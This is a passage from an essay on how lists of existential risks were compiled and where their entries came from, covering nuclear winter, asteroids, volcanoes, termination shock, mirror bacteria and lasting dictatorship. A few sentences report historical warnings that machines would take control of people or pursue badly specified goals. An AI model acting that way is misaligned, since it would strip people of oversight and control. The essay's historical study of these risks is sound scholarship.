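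- **The way the harm spreads around the world.** Wind and ocean currents can carry it, and so can human networks such as air travel and the internet. It can also travel with replicators, which are things that copy themselves, such as viruses and computer worms.
- **The failure to prevent or limit it.** Individuals, relations between people, institutions, or arrangements beyond any one institution may fail.

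Even these broad groups give 7 × 3 × 4 = 84 combinations, and each group has many subdivisions. Avin and colleagues used the first two dimensions to make a table in which each cell pairs a critical system with a way of spreading. They marked which cells each of eight scenarios would fill: an asteroid impact, a supervolcanic eruption, a natural pandemic, ecosystem collapse, nuclear war, an engineered pathogen, weaponised AI and termination shock.

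The table leaves out the third dimension because including it would have split the scenarios into many smaller ones. For instance, a pandemic that starts with a laboratory escape calls for different precautions from one that better monitoring of animal diseases would have caught.

An empty cell means that none of the eight scenarios would damage that system in that way. The combination might be impossible, too mild to matter, or a danger that nobody has described. One of the paper's passing examples is a virus that infects several species of fish and spreads on ocean currents. None of the eight scenarios is about fish, but a researcher searching for undescribed dangers could arrive at this one by combining a biological replicator, ocean currents and the food supply. Marine biologists would then have to judge whether such a virus is plausible, and food researchers whether people could replace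 the lost fish.

No single team has the expertise to do this for every cell. Avin and colleagues proposed asking specialists in each field for short summaries of the evidence, which editors would collect and keep up to date. They hoped that exploring neglected parts of the grid would uncover "unknown unknowns", but they did not report finding any, and they accepted that even an exhaustive search could miss something. They had picked the eight scenarios partly for being familiar, so those scenarios could not show what new risks people might find by using the grid.

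The grid was more useful for showing what known risks have in common. Ways of producing food without sunlight, for instance, would help after an asteroid impact, a supervolcanic eruption or a nuclear war. Two years before Covid-19, Avin and colleagues also raised the question of how society would function if a pandemic forced people to limit contact.

The grid has its own gap. It starts from threats to humanity's ability to survive, so it has no obvious place for a permanent worldwide dictatorship that keeps its subjects fed and healthy. Bostrom and Ord both listed such a dictatorship as an existential risk.

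### How the severity threshold changes a list's length

A list of 153 crises and a list of eight global catastrophic risks can both be right if they use different thresholds for harm. Mass unemployment belongs on a list of things that could seriously harm a society. It would drop off if the list were limited to things that could kill a tenth of the world's population, unless the compiler thought it could cause something much worse, such as a major war. Some of the remaining risks would drop off too if the list were limited to things that could cause human extinction.

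Raising the threshold also changes how probable a single entry looks. Willis and colleagues give approximate frequencies for three sizes of asteroid or comet.

| Width of object | Area devastated | How often it happens |
|---|---|---|
| 30 metres | A city | Every 100 years |
| 300 metres | A country | Every 100,000 years |
| 3 kilometres | The whole world | Every 10 million years |

A city planner and a philosopher could both list "asteroid impact" and mean events whose frequencies differ by a factor of 100,000.

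Stauffer and colleagues put the chance of a volcanic eruption of magnitude 7 or more at 1 in 6 per century, and warn that the resulting loss of sunlight could disrupt food supplies for a billion people or more. Willis and colleagues consider supereruptions, the largest class, which happen about once every 15,000 years. Their chance per century is roughly 1 in 150, about 25 times lower.

Stauffer and colleagues acknowledge that the common threshold of 10 per cent of the population is arbitrary. Other researchers have proposed a minimum of 25 per cent, along with severe disruption of systems such as food supply, so that only disasters unprecedented in history would qualify.

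The kind of harm matters as well as the number of deaths. The 2022 Act defines an existential risk as the potential for an outcome that would result in human extinction, according to AEI's *Global Existential Risks* (2024). Bostrom's permanent dictatorship does not meet that definition, though it might still count as a global catastrophic risk.

A list can have a very high threshold for severity and still be long. Avin and colleagues, for example, cite a 2015 roadmap by Alexey Turchin with 100 "doomsday scenarios". A compiler can reach such a number by dividing categories finely or by including very improbable scenarios.

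The period a list covers also affects which risks rank highest. In 2025 the World Economic Forum reported the views of 900 experts, who thought misinformation would be the most severe risk over the next two years and extreme weather over the next ten, according to *What could go wrong?*. Eurasia Group, a political risk consultancy, listed a "US political revolution" first among its risks for 2026, according to a comparison by the World Academy of Art and Science. That list might well be useful to a business planning for next year, but it would not help anyone estimate the chance of human extinction.

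Editors sometimes choose to cover fewer risks. The Global Challenges Foundation's *Global Catastrophic Risks 2020* has chapters on eight, while the 2026 edition concentrates on five. DKKV's *Global Catastrophic Risks Report 2026*, a summary of the later edition, describes these as five of the greatest risks facing humanity, so the shorter list is no reason to think the foundation had stopped worrying about the others.

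### Whether agreement between lists is independent

Lists with similar thresholds look very much alike.

| Entry | Avin and colleagues, 2018 | Global Challenges Foundation, 2020 | Sepasspour, 2023 | Willis and colleagues, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear war | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Pandemics | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Engineered pathogens | Yes | With chemical weapons | As biotechnology | Under pandemics |
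| Asteroids | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Supervolcanoes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Artificial intelligence | Weaponised AI | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Climate change | Termination shock only | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Ecological collapse | Yes | Yes | Yes | No separate entry |

If four teams had reached these lists without reading one another or the same books, their agreement would be strong evidence. Suppose, with made-up figures, each compiler has a 1 in 5 chance of wrongly including a given minor risk. The chance that four independent compilers all include it is (1/5)⁴, or 1 in 625. If three of them copy the first, the chance is still 1 in 5. Real compilers fall between these extremes, since most read their predecessors and do some checking of their own.

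These works show clear signs of shared reading. Avin and colleagues cite Asimov, Bostrom, Rees, Posner and the 2008 volume, and Rees is one of the paper's authors. Sepasspour counted mentions in earlier works, so his result could hardly have differed much from theirs. Stauffer and colleagues began with a review of publications on global catastrophic and existential risk, and thanked Avin for his comments. Two of the seven, Mani and Sundaram, work at the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk in Cambridge, where Avin's classification has guided much of the research.

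The UN survey is a better check, because its respondents came from expert groups linked to the UN's disaster office, and many probably had little to do with existential risk research. They agreed with the usual lists about nuclear weapons, pandemics and volcanic eruptions, and complained that AI and climate change were missing. Stauffer and colleagues concluded that the results fit the existing literature, which is true of these five risks, but asteroids are missing from the top ten and algal blooms are an odd addition. The survey gives some independent support to the best-known entries and much less to the exact list of eight.

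Governments' risk assessments agree even less. *What could go wrong?* compares assessments from Switzerland, the United Kingdom, the Netherlands, New Zealand and Canada, and finds that only climate change and pandemics appear in all five. Switzerland's also covers AI, asteroids and supervolcanoes, while the United Kingdom's leaves out asteroids. A risk's absence from some of these assessments is weak evidence against it, since some governments concentrate on smaller, local disasters such as floods.

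Copying from earlier lists matters less when there is direct evidence for a risk. Anyone who doubts that asteroids belong on a list can check the geological record and astronomers' observations. Willis and colleagues found little evidence of either kind for AI, so another list that includes it adds almost nothing unless its compilers have examined the arguments themselves.

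## Where the main entries came from

Compilers could copy the main entries from one another because other people had already described the dangers. Most of those people were scientists or engineers, a few were novelists, and hardly any set out to study the end of humanity. Whether the compilers inherited the risks from them depends on how much of the work those people had already done.

For a hazard to be listed as an existential risk, people had to identify it, find a mechanism by which it could do worldwide harm, and argue that the harm could be permanent and deprive humanity of its whole future. Different people usually took these steps, often decades apart and not always in that order.

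### Natural dangers

In 1694 the astronomer Edmond Halley proposed that a comet had caused Noah's flood by hitting the Earth, according to Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of existential risk*. Firm evidence of large impacts came only in 1960, when the geologist Eugene Shoemaker proved that meteorites had made some of the Earth's craters, in collisions far bigger than any in recorded history.

The mechanism came from the physicist Luis Alvarez and his son Walter, a geologist. In 1980 they proposed that an asteroid had killed the dinosaurs by throwing up enough dust to block the sunlight, so that plants died and animals starved. When Luis Alvarez lectured on the idea in 1979, the climate scientist Stephen Schneider pointed out from the audience that the dust would also cool the land. The American Institute of Physics' *Wintry Doom* (2022), a history of the episode, cites a 1983 calculation that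 the continents could have cooled by as much as 40°C for up to a year. Many geologists scoffed at the asteroid theory because their profession had spent much of the nineteenth century working to get rid of theories of sudden catastrophe.

The Alvarezes wanted to know why the dinosaurs died. By 1994, David Morrison and other scientists were writing about the impact hazard in a chapter that Bostrom cites for his asteroid entry. In 1996, Leslie listed impacts among the possible causes of human extinction.

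Geologists were also well ahead of the philosophers on volcanoes. The 1815 eruption of Tambora in Indonesia cooled the world by about 1°C and caused crop failures and famine as far away as Europe. Timelines Wiki dates the first use of the word "supervolcano" to 1949 and the discovery of supervolcanoes to the early 1970s. In 1992 the geologists Michael Rampino and Stephen Self argued that the far larger eruption of Toba, about 74,000 years ago, had caused a volcanic winter. Geologists had therefore described both the hazard and the mechanism ten years before Bostrom rejected supervolcanoes as too unlikely to matter.

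Stellar explosions have a similar history. The physicist Malvin Ruderman proposed in 1974 that radiation from a nearby supernova could strip away much of the ozone layer. People already knew about natural disease, but the novelist Mary Shelley seems to have been the first to imagine a plague that nearly wipes out humanity, in *The Last Man* (1826).

### How scientists found nuclear winter

The first atomic bombs exploded in 1945, and the first quantitative estimate of how smoke from a nuclear war would dim the sun appeared in 1982. Between those years, many people argued that nuclear war could end humanity, but they mostly feared dangers other than smoke.

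The astronomer Carl Sagan opened his *Foreign Affairs* article *Nuclear War and Climatic Catastrophe* (1983) with some early warnings from physicists. Edward Teller wrote in February 1947 that one could imagine an atomic war endangering human survival. In 1949 Enrico Fermi and I. I. Rabi called the existence of a hydrogen bomb a danger to humanity. These statements did not explain how the weapons would kill everyone.

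Scientists soon identified radioactive fallout as a possible cause of human extinction. In 1950 the physicist Leo Szilard warned that someone could rig a hydrogen bomb to produce enough fallout to kill everyone on Earth. In 1955 Bertrand Russell, Albert Einstein and other scientists declared that a war with hydrogen bombs might put an end to the human race, and that nobody knew how far the radioactive particles would spread. Nevil Shute's novel *On the Beach* brought the idea to the public with a story about the last survivors in Australia, waiting for the wind to carry the fallout to them.

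Fallout turned out to be unlikely to kill everyone. Sagan explained that a large hydrogen bomb lifts much of its debris into the stratosphere, where it can travel round the world. But this debris takes about a year to come down, and by then most of its radioactivity has decayed. Debris from smaller explosions stays lower and falls sooner, while it is still very dangerous, so it does most of its damage downwind of the targets.

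Sagan still expected fallout to kill enormous numbers of people. In a war of 10,000 megatons (equivalent to 10 billion tons of TNT), the fallout plumes could give people outdoors a lethal dose across more than 30 per cent of the land in the northern middle latitudes. Most of the world's land would be outside the plumes. Ladish, in *Nuclear war is unlikely to cause human extinction*, adds that radiation would fall to survivable levels within weeks even in the worst places. Szilard, by contrast, was describing a bomb rigged to kill everyone.

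In 1956 the US Weather Bureau thought a nuclear war could conceivably put enough dust into the stratosphere to start an ice age, but it did not publicise its study. *Nuclear winter a matter of degrees*, a 1985 article in *Physics Today*, cites two reports that Robert Ayres at the Hudson Institute and E. S. Batten at RAND wrote in the mid-1960s. Studies from that period mentioned smoke from burning targets as a possible danger to the climate, but nobody calculated how much smoke there would be or how much light it would block.

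In 1975 a panel of the US National Academy of Sciences compared the dust and smoke from a nuclear war with those of a large volcanic eruption, and concluded that the effects "would probably lie within normal global climatic variability". It expected serious but temporary damage to the ozone layer, and admitted that too little was known about climate to rule out more dramatic changes. Critics replied in 1977 that vast firestorms might pollute the air badly enough to drive *Homo sapiens* to extinction. The first numerical estimate of such effects came five years later.

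Paul Crutzen, a Dutch atmospheric chemist, supplied one entry because he happened to know about smoke. He had helped show that aircraft emissions could destroy ozone, and had recently collected smoke samples in Brazil to test a claim about carbon dioxide from burning forests. When he reread the 1975 review, he noticed that the panel had concentrated on dust. According to Reason's *Nuclear Winter* (1985), he had first worried about ozone. In 1982 he and an American chemist, John Birks, predicted that nuclear explosions could start enough forest fires to cover much of the sky with thick smoke for months.

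Another group began by studying Mars, where a giant dust storm had cooled the planet's surface. Its members, Sagan, James Pollack and Brian Toon, wanted to apply what they had learned to the Earth. *Nuclear Winter* (Sagan 1983), an article for the magazine *Parade*, describes how they first tried their method on volcanoes. They calculated how much the Earth should cool after a major eruption, usually a fraction of a degree, and their results agreed well with measurements. They then joined Thomas Ackerman and Richard Turco, who had studied the effects of nuclear weapons for years and had also been working on the dinosaurs. Turco coined the phrase "nuclear winter", according to Physics Today's *Atmospheric calculations suggest a nuclear winter*.

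Their main case was a war of 5,000 megatons, and Sagan gave the assumptions about what would burn. They imply these amounts of smoke:

- inner cities: 12,000 km² × 10 g burned per cm² × 1.1% rising as smoke ≈ 13 million tonnes
- suburbs: 230,000 km² × 1.5 g burned per cm² × 3.6% rising as smoke ≈ 124 million tonnes

The total of about 137 million tonnes of soot is above the roughly 100 million at which the team expected severe effects to begin. Spread evenly over half the Northern Hemisphere, it comes to only about a gram per square metre. But soot is dark and absorbs sunlight high in the air, so the air there warms while the ground below cools.

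The team expected average daylight to fall to a few per cent of normal and temperatures far from the sea to drop by tens of degrees. A drop of 12 to 15°C would be enough to end wheat and corn production in the United States, even if farms and machinery were undamaged. The heated smoke would also change atmospheric circulation and carry the cold and dark across the equator within weeks.

The war needed was surprisingly small. In one case the combatants used just 100 megatons, 0.8 per cent of the world's strategic arsenals, but dropped them on the centres of 100 cities, and the climatic effects were still devastating. Nuclear tests had released several times as much energy without any such result. Sagan answered that the tests took place over many years, in deserts and tundra and on coral atolls, where there was little to set on fire.

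In their 1990 review *Climate and Smoke*, the same five scientists credited Crutzen and Birks with recognising that smoke could dim the sun over most of the hemisphere and disturb the weather. They described their own contribution as working out the quantities, the physical processes and the effects on climate.

The calculations had an obvious weakness, because they followed particles up and down a single column of air and left out movement across the globe. Sagan thought a better model might reduce the northern cooling by about 30 per cent, which he still considered catastrophic. The scientists announced their results in 1983, openly aiming to promote arms control, and critics, mostly opponents of disarmament, quickly attacked the model. Schneider and a colleague concluded a few years later that a ruinous "nuclear fall" was more likely than an apocalyptic winter. But the American Institute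 of Physics reports that in far more advanced models from this century, a full-scale war leads to years of frozen summers and kills perhaps half of humanity.

The main uncertainties are still about smoke. In the National Academies' *Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War* (2025), an expert committee said that researchers know too little about how much of a modern city would burn, how high the smoke would rise and how quickly rain would wash it out. Many earlier studies assumed wars with tens of thousands of powerful warheads, more than today's arsenals could supply, but the committee's largest scenario uses 2,000. Ross's *How Would Nuclear War Affect Climate?* (2025) describes scientists as still divided.

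### A new risk or a new mechanism?

The Pulitzer Center calls the 1983 finding "a new reason to fear nuclear war", which seems about right. The fear itself was old, and physicists had worried about human survival since 1947. In a December 1984 study reviewing the finding, the National Academies wrote that scientists had long known a nuclear war would fill the air with particles, but that the idea of severe cooling far from the targets was "of rather recent origin".

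The argument about humanity's future also predates the philosophers' lists. Sagan wrote that if he had to quantify extinction, he would include everyone in future generations who would never be born. A year later, the philosopher Derek Parfit argued in *Reasons and Persons* that destroying mankind would be much worse than most people think. Hear This Idea quotes both and traces the idea back to Henry Sidgwick, who in 1874 called failing to prevent human extinction the greatest conceivable crime from a utilitarian point of view.

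So nuclear winter was a new mechanism for an inherited risk, but its discovery was far more important than many new entries would have been. If it made the estimated chance that a nuclear war would end in existential catastrophe ten times higher, it made the estimated risk ten times larger without adding an entry to the list. It also meant that neutral countries were in danger. Before 1982, someone in Argentina could reasonably have hoped to sit out a war between the superpowers. *Nuclear Winter* (Turco, Toon and colleagues, 1983), published in *Science*, described the combination of cold, darkness and radioactivity as a serious threat to the war's survivors and to other species.

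Another reason to keep the question open is that fallout once seemed enough to explain how nuclear war might end humanity, but it was not. Nuclear winter is better supported, but killing half of humanity would still fall some way short of extinction. The claim that nuclear war is an existential risk now depends heavily on uncertain parts of the nuclear winter argument, including whether the survivors could rebuild.

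### Dangers from industry and new technology

In 1896 the Swedish chemist Svante Arrhenius calculated how much the planet would warm if carbon dioxide increased, and he later suggested that cold countries would benefit. Global warming became widely recognised as a danger only in the 1980s. The version on Bostrom's list is the runaway greenhouse, in which warming causes more warming until the Earth ends up like Venus. He cites nobody for it, but planetary scientists had been studying the greenhouse effect on Venus since the 1960s. Some of the most worrying evidence came later, when geologists concluded that greenhouse gases from volcanoes had caused the other great extinctions.

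Writers had warned about other environmental damage for at least as long. William Vogt and Henry Fairfield Osborn Jr. both published books about the destruction of nature in 1948, and *The Limits to Growth* argued in 1972 that the Earth would run out of resources during the following century. Bostrom counted resource depletion as an existential risk because people might be unable to rebuild civilisation after a collapse if earlier generations had used up the easily mined coal, oil and metals. The astronomer Fred Hoyle had made this argument about rebuilding in the 1960s.

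The idea of using disease as a weapon was already familiar by 1925, when governments banned it in the Geneva Protocol. Concern about altered genes came later. In 1974 the biochemist Paul Berg and his colleagues asked other scientists to postpone certain gene-splicing experiments until they understood the risks. Bostrom's sources for his engineered "doomsday virus" date from 2000 and 2001. One is an American intelligence report on global trends, and the others concern the Australian mousepox accident. The altered virus in that accident killed half of the vaccinated mice, so a similar change to a human disease might make vaccines against it fail.

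People worried about intelligent machines before there were any computers. In 1863 Samuel Butler wrote in a New Zealand newspaper that machines were evolving and would one day rule over people. Alan Turing, a founder of computer science, also said in a 1951 lecture that we should expect machines to take control. In 1960 the mathematician Norbert Wiener warned that a machine might pursue a goal its makers had specified badly. Five years later the statistician I. J. Good argued that a machine clever enough to design better machines would start an "intelligence explosion" that left people far behind. He thought human survival depended on building such a machine soon, so he did not mean this mainly as a warning. The mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge was gloomier in 1993 and named human extinction as one possible result.

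Self-replicating nanotechnology, which Bostrom ranked first on his 2002 list, is one of the entries he drew most heavily from earlier writers, chiefly the engineer Eric Drexler. Drexler's *Engines of Creation* (1986) explained how tiny replicators could spread faster than anyone could stop them, and warned that they could destroy the living world. Bostrom cited him for much of the case for ranking nanotechnology first, including the difficulty of regulating it and the judgement that malice was a bigger danger than accident. Mark Gubrud had also argued that the technology would lead to an unstable arms race.

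Physicists identified the risks from their own experiments. In 1946 Edward Teller and two colleagues wrote a report on the Manhattan Project's earlier worry that a nuclear explosion could ignite the atmosphere. In 1980 Sidney Coleman and Frank De Luccia described how empty space might be unstable and decay into a lower-energy state, and in 1982 Michael Turner and Frank Wilczek asked in *Nature* whether our own vacuum was unstable in this way. A bubble of decaying vacuum would destroy everything it reached, so philosophers have little to add about what it would mean for humanity's future.

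### Stories that came before the science

Several of these dangers appeared in fiction before scientists had good reason to fear them. In *Don't Worry*, Anders Sandberg recalls discussing with the historian Thomas Moynihan how often a familiar story comes before the discovery that makes its events possible. His example is the nuclear chain reaction that destroys the world, which writers were using in the first years of the twentieth century, decades before Szilard thought of a workable chain reaction in 1933.

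Scientists laughed at this idea. "Don't Worry—It Can't Happen", a short article in *Scientific American* in 1940, reassured readers that experiments with uranium would not blow up New York. French physicists had tried to start a chain reaction in a mass of uranium under water, but it had died out because the neutrons moved too fast to split many more atoms. The experiment was sound, but engineers could change its conditions by slowing the neutrons down, as they do in a reactor, or by using a material that fast neutrons split easily, as they did in the bomb. Sandberg remarks that people sometimes make tropes true.

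Nuclear winter also has a precursor in fiction. In "Tomorrow's Children", a March 1947 story by Poul Anderson and F. N. Waldrop, dust from a nuclear war blocks the sun and brings a "Fimbulwinter", the great winter of Norse myth. Hear This Idea credits the Russian prince Vladimir Odoevsky with the first speculation on "omnicide", the deliberate killing of everyone, in an 1844 story in which an overcrowded humanity blows up the planet on purpose. Lord Byron had already wondered whether people might one day defend themselves against a comet by using steam to hurl mountains at it.

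Such examples are easy to overrate, because novelists have imagined thousands of catastrophes and people remember the few that scientists later took seriously. Stories also rarely get the mechanism right. Anderson and Waldrop described the darkness and the cold but blamed dust, and it took a chemist who had measured smoke to see why dust was the lesser problem. Fiction can suggest a hazard and convey what losing everything would mean, but it provides very little evidence about whether the hazard could occur.

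### What the compilers added

The table gives early, clear statements of each contribution. Someone may well have written about a given danger before the people named here.

| Risk | Identified the hazard | Proposed a mechanism for worldwide harm | Argued that it threatens humanity's survival or whole future |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asteroids and comets | Halley, astronomer, 1694 | Alvarez and Alvarez, physicist and geologist, 1980 | Leslie, philosopher, 1996 |
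| Supervolcanoes | Geologists, early 1970s | Rampino and Self, geologists, 1992 | Leslie, 1996 |
| Natural disease | Known from experience | Known from past epidemics | Shelley, novelist, 1826 |
| Nuclear war | Physicists, 1940s | Fallout: Szilard, physicist, 1950. Winter: Crutzen and Birks, chemists, 1982; Turco and colleagues, 1983 | Teller, physicist, 1947; Sagan, astronomer, 1983; Parfit, philosopher, 1984 |
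| Climate change | Arrhenius, chemist, 1896 | Planetary scientists, from the 1960s | Leslie, 1996 |
| Engineered pathogens | Governments, 1925, for germ weapons; Berg and colleagues, biologists, 1974, for altered genes | Jackson and colleagues, virus researchers, 2001, in part | Leslie, 1996 |
| Machine intelligence | Butler, writer, 1863; Turing, mathematician, 1951 | Wiener, mathematician, 1960; Good, statistician, 1965 | Vinge, mathematician and novelist, 1993 |
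| Nanotechnology | Drexler, engineer, 1986 | Drexler, 1986 | Drexler, 1986 |
| Physics accidents | Manhattan Project physicists, 1940s | Coleman and De Luccia, physicists, 1980, for vacuum decay | Follows from the mechanism |
| Permanent dictatorship | Huxley, novelist, 1932 | Bostrom, philosopher, 2002 | Bostrom, 2002 |

Philosophers appear mainly in the last column of dates and are almost absent from the first two. Asimov's 1979 survey could arguably be credited in some of the cells that name Leslie. The people who found the mechanisms were usually working on another problem. The Alvarezes were studying dinosaurs, Sagan's group was studying Mars, and the Australian researchers wanted to control mice. Compilers of lists depend on such people because they are unlikely to learn from general reading about catastrophe how much sunlight a gram of soot blocks.

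Bostrom, however, wrote in 2002 that some of the gravest threats had gone "almost unrecognized". He probably had nanotechnology and machine intelligence in mind, since the abstract of his paper contrasts them with the well-known danger of nuclear war. But his own references show that Drexler, Vinge and others had been writing about both for years, and Bill Joy's *Wired* essay had caused a public argument about them in 2000. His remark makes better sense as a complaint about neglect, since he can hardly have meant that nobody had thought of these threats. He was surprised by how little systematic work anyone had done on existential risks, and he was surely right that there had been little.

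When Bostrom announced the paper in 2001, he said it offered a classification of the risks and arguments that ordinary risk management could not cope with them and that humanity had a substantial chance of falling victim to one. He did not claim to have discovered any of the hazards. Of the ten named bangs on his list, only the shutdown of a simulation rests mainly on his own work.

Bostrom took one hazard on his 2002 list from a novel and contributed his own argument for including it. The dictatorship in Aldous Huxley's *Brave New World* had long been famous, but readers had taken it mostly as a warning about a bad society. Bostrom asked what would make such a government permanent. He suggested that advanced surveillance or mind control could protect it against every rebellion, and he listed it alongside extinction because humanity would lose its future either way.

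Later researchers have also improved the way people assess dangers that physicists had already raised. Sandberg and his colleagues examined the safety arguments for the Large Hadron Collider, the particle accelerator near Geneva, and found a problem that affects any claim of a very small risk. The argument itself may contain a mistake:

P(disaster) = P(argument sound) × P(disaster, if sound) + P(argument flawed) × P(disaster, if flawed)

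Suppose a safety argument, if sound, would put the chance of disaster at one in a billion, but one such argument in a thousand is flawed. The overall risk then depends almost entirely on how dangerous the experiment would be if the physicists had made an error. Sandberg recommends making several independent arguments for safety, so that a mistake in one does not undermine the whole case. This reasoning added no risks to the lists, but it changed how reassured people could be about the risks already on them.

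## Risks proposed since 2002

Researchers have continued to propose existential risks since Bostrom published his list. These later proposals are a better test of the field's originality than the early ones, because the first compilers took most of their entries from a century of warnings by scientists and novelists, and had used up much of that stock by 2002. If people who study existential risk can find new dangers themselves, their proposals since then should include some. Any estimates of these later risks should also show whether they tend to be smaller.

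Researchers have presumably looked into many proposed risks and quietly dropped them, so the ones people still discuss probably look more serious than a typical proposal did when someone first made it.

### Simulation shutdown

Bostrom's most original entry, the shutdown of a simulation we may live in, dates from 2002. He argued that future civilisations may have enormous computing power and may use some of it to simulate their ancestors in fine detail. If they run many such simulations, almost all minds like ours are simulated, and we should take seriously the possibility that ours are too. If they are, whoever runs the simulation could switch it off. Bostrom knew some readers would find it frivolous to list this beside nuclear war, but he thought it would be "intellectually dishonest" to leave it out unless somebody refuted the argument.

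The shutdown of a simulation we live in is a new category, even if the others are defined broadly, because its cause would lie outside the world in which the other risks arise. Few later compilers included it. Bostrom had already said that our own actions could prompt a shutdown. The philosopher Preston Greene later argued, more specifically, that experiments to find out whether we live in a simulation might provoke one.

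Nobody has a usable estimate of its size, which would be the product of two probabilities:

size = P(we live in a simulation) × P(it ends this century, if we do)

Bostrom's argument bears only on the first. The second depends on the aims and resources of beings we know nothing about, so someone who accepts the whole argument could still put it at one in ten or one in a billion.

### Warming after solar geoengineering stops

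Climate scientists rather than philosophers identified termination shock, the sudden warming that would follow if people stopped using reflective particles to cool the planet. The particles would fall out of the stratosphere within about five years. In climate models, temperatures then rise by about 2°C a decade, ten times the current rate, until they reach the level they would have reached without the particles.

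In *Double Catastrophe*, Baum, Maher and Haqq-Misra (2013) argued that another catastrophe could make everyone stop adding particles to the stratosphere, despite the strong reasons to continue. It would have to be very large if many countries could each keep up the supply. They judged that neither the Second World War nor the First World War combined with the 1918 influenza would have been enough, because both left countries such as the United States with their technology intact.

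A worse pandemic or a nuclear war might be enough, and the survivors would have to cope with the warming as well. Farmers who had run out of fuel and fertiliser would have to grow food in a climate that changed every few years, with no forecasters to tell them what to plant and perhaps no suitable seed. After a nuclear war, soot could first chill the fields, and the temperature would then rise sharply as the soot and the reflective particles cleared. Baum and colleagues could not rule out human extinction, although they described their sketch of the survivors' prospects as exploratory.

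Catastrophe researchers took termination shock and its mechanism from climate scientists and added a reason why it might ruin humanity permanently. The same thing had happened with asteroids. Avin and colleagues gave termination shock its own scenario in 2018, but it would also fit under climate change on most lists.

Termination shock is hard to classify because a different disaster has to trigger it. Tang and Kemp (2024), in *A Fate Worse Than Warming?*, call it a latent risk, one that stays dormant until conditions change. Critics had replied that governments would have several months to restart the cooling and could easily afford to. Tang and Kemp doubt that governments behave so sensibly in a crisis. An extra three billion doses of Covid-19 vaccine, they note, would have brought benefits of $17.4 trillion at a cost of at most $120 billion, yet production stayed far too low. They conclude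 that the worst cases of termination shock are worse than the worst cases of climate change. This applies only if a global calamity interrupts a programme that has been masking a great deal of warming.

For Baum and colleagues, the decision to start cooling the planet should depend mainly on this comparison:

P(permanent destruction of civilisation, with cooling) < P(permanent destruction of civilisation, without it)

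Nobody has quantified either side. Tang and Kemp cite a model that estimates a 0.9 per cent annual chance of an inadvertent nuclear war between the United States and Russia. At that rate, a cooling programme lasting 50 years would have about a 36 per cent chance of coinciding with such a war. The overall risk also depends on how likely it is that anyone will run such a programme on a large scale, that a war would stop it for years, and that humanity would never recover from the combination.

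### Mirror-image bacteria

Many of the molecules in living things could exist in left-handed or right-handed forms, but all known organisms use the same set. Mirror bacteria would be made of the opposite forms, but none exist. In December 2024, *Confronting risks of mirror life* (Adamala, Agashe, Belkaid and colleagues, *Science*) warned that such bacteria could pose an extraordinary danger because the immune systems of people, animals and plants might fail to recognise them.

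Concern about mirror life predates the warning. A 2010 article in *Wired*, quoted in a presentation on the National Academies website, said that "mirror life wouldn't have any predators or diseases to limit its reproduction" and that somebody would have to keep an eye on this. The remark was correct, but it was far from an analysis of the risk.

Accounts differ on who got mirror life taken seriously as a risk. The New York Times (2024) reports that Kevin Esvelt, an MIT biologist who studies the risks of biotechnology, had vaguely wondered about the danger, came to take it seriously, and raised it with Open Philanthropy, a funder of research on threats to humanity. Ornes writes in *No one’s sure if synthetic mirror life will kill us all* that someone in Open Philanthropy's biosecurity group had suggested looking into mirror life, and that Esvelt, whose work Open Philanthropy began funding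 in 2019, then started reading about it. Open Philanthropy later brought researchers working on mirror cells together with immunologists, plant biologists and evolutionary biologists.

On either account, people whose job was to look for catastrophic risks helped raise the question, and specialists who could judge the biology answered it. This is the best example so far of the field finding a danger by deliberately searching for one. The specialists needed some persuading. Jonathan Jones, a plant biologist, told The New York Times that it took him a while to take the idea seriously.

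Two of the 38 signatories, writing for Think Global Health, say that the group included two Nobel laureates and 16 members of national academies, and that someone could build mirror bacteria within 10 to 30 years. Several of the group had once hoped to create them, according to JCVI, an American genomics institute where one of them works. They now argued that nobody should do so unless compelling evidence showed that the danger was not extraordinary.

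Foundations responded quickly. The announcement *Technical report on mirror bacteria feasibility and risks* says Sloan, Packard and others joined Open Philanthropy in a fund to coordinate further study. Governments have been slower. In *Principles for Communicating the Risks of Mirror Life*, a RAND paper from July 2026, Parker, Crawford and colleagues found that few non-specialists had heard of the subject and that governments had not yet set out policies on it. The Straits Times' *Mirror life and why we should avoid creating it* called for global rules that would still allow work on useful mirror molecules.

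In a second report, RAND researchers judge the potential effects of mirror life to be worse than those of earlier pandemics and wars, according to Homeland Security Newswire's *A U.S. Strategy to Prevent the Creation of Mirror Life*. But they started from the biologists' assessment, so their agreement adds little evidence that it is right. KZ24's *Опасность зеркальной жизни*, a Russian-language news article, reports that official British science advisers were more cautious. They stressed the uncertainty, because reversed molecules might help a bacterium escape the immune system but also make it harder for the bacterium to infect ordinary cells.

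Nobody seems to have published a probability that mirror bacteria will cause an existential catastrophe. The 10-to-30-year estimate covers only when the technology could be ready, not how likely anyone is to use it or whether humanity would survive.

### Lasting dictatorship and locked-in values

Bostrom's list already included two versions of a permanent worldwide dictatorship, so later writers mainly added detail. In the 2008 volume's chapter on totalitarianism, the economist Bryan Caplan argued that past totalitarian regimes had weakened when their leaders died and when their subjects could see freer countries doing better. A world government would have no freer neighbours, and new technology might help it control the choice of future leaders.

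Unusually, Caplan gave a number. He put the chance that a totalitarian world government will arise within the next thousand years, and then last for at least another thousand, at 5 per cent. If the chance is the same in every century, that comes to:

1 − 0.95^(1/10) ≈ 0.005, or about 1 in 200 per century

This is about five times Ord's estimate for nuclear war, though Caplan offered it as a guess, and a regime that lasts a thousand years need not be permanent. Dickens notes that Dennis Pamlin and Stuart Armstrong's 2015 report on twelve global risks gave no figure for bad global governance. Ord's table has no separate line for dystopias either. The closest is "other anthropogenic risks", at 1 in 50, which presumably covers several things besides dictatorship.

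One set of values could also become permanent without a dictator. MacAskill and Assadi (2026), in *Against Maxipok*, expect values, institutions and the distribution of power to become fixed during the coming century. This could happen through institutions that advanced AI enforces, or through the early settlement of space, since whoever arrives first may set the rules for everyone later. Bostrom had already warned in 2002 that choices in the near future might start an unstoppable evolutionary process that would slowly destroy what people value.

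MacAskill and Assadi's argument does not fit easily on a list of existential risks, and they did not mean it to. They reject "Maxipok", the principle that people should above all maximise the chance of avoiding existential catastrophe, because decisions that fall well short of catastrophe could still make the whole future much better or worse. Even a high probability that values will be locked in would not be an estimate of existential risk, because those values might be good, or only somewhat worse than the alternatives.

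### Astronomical suffering

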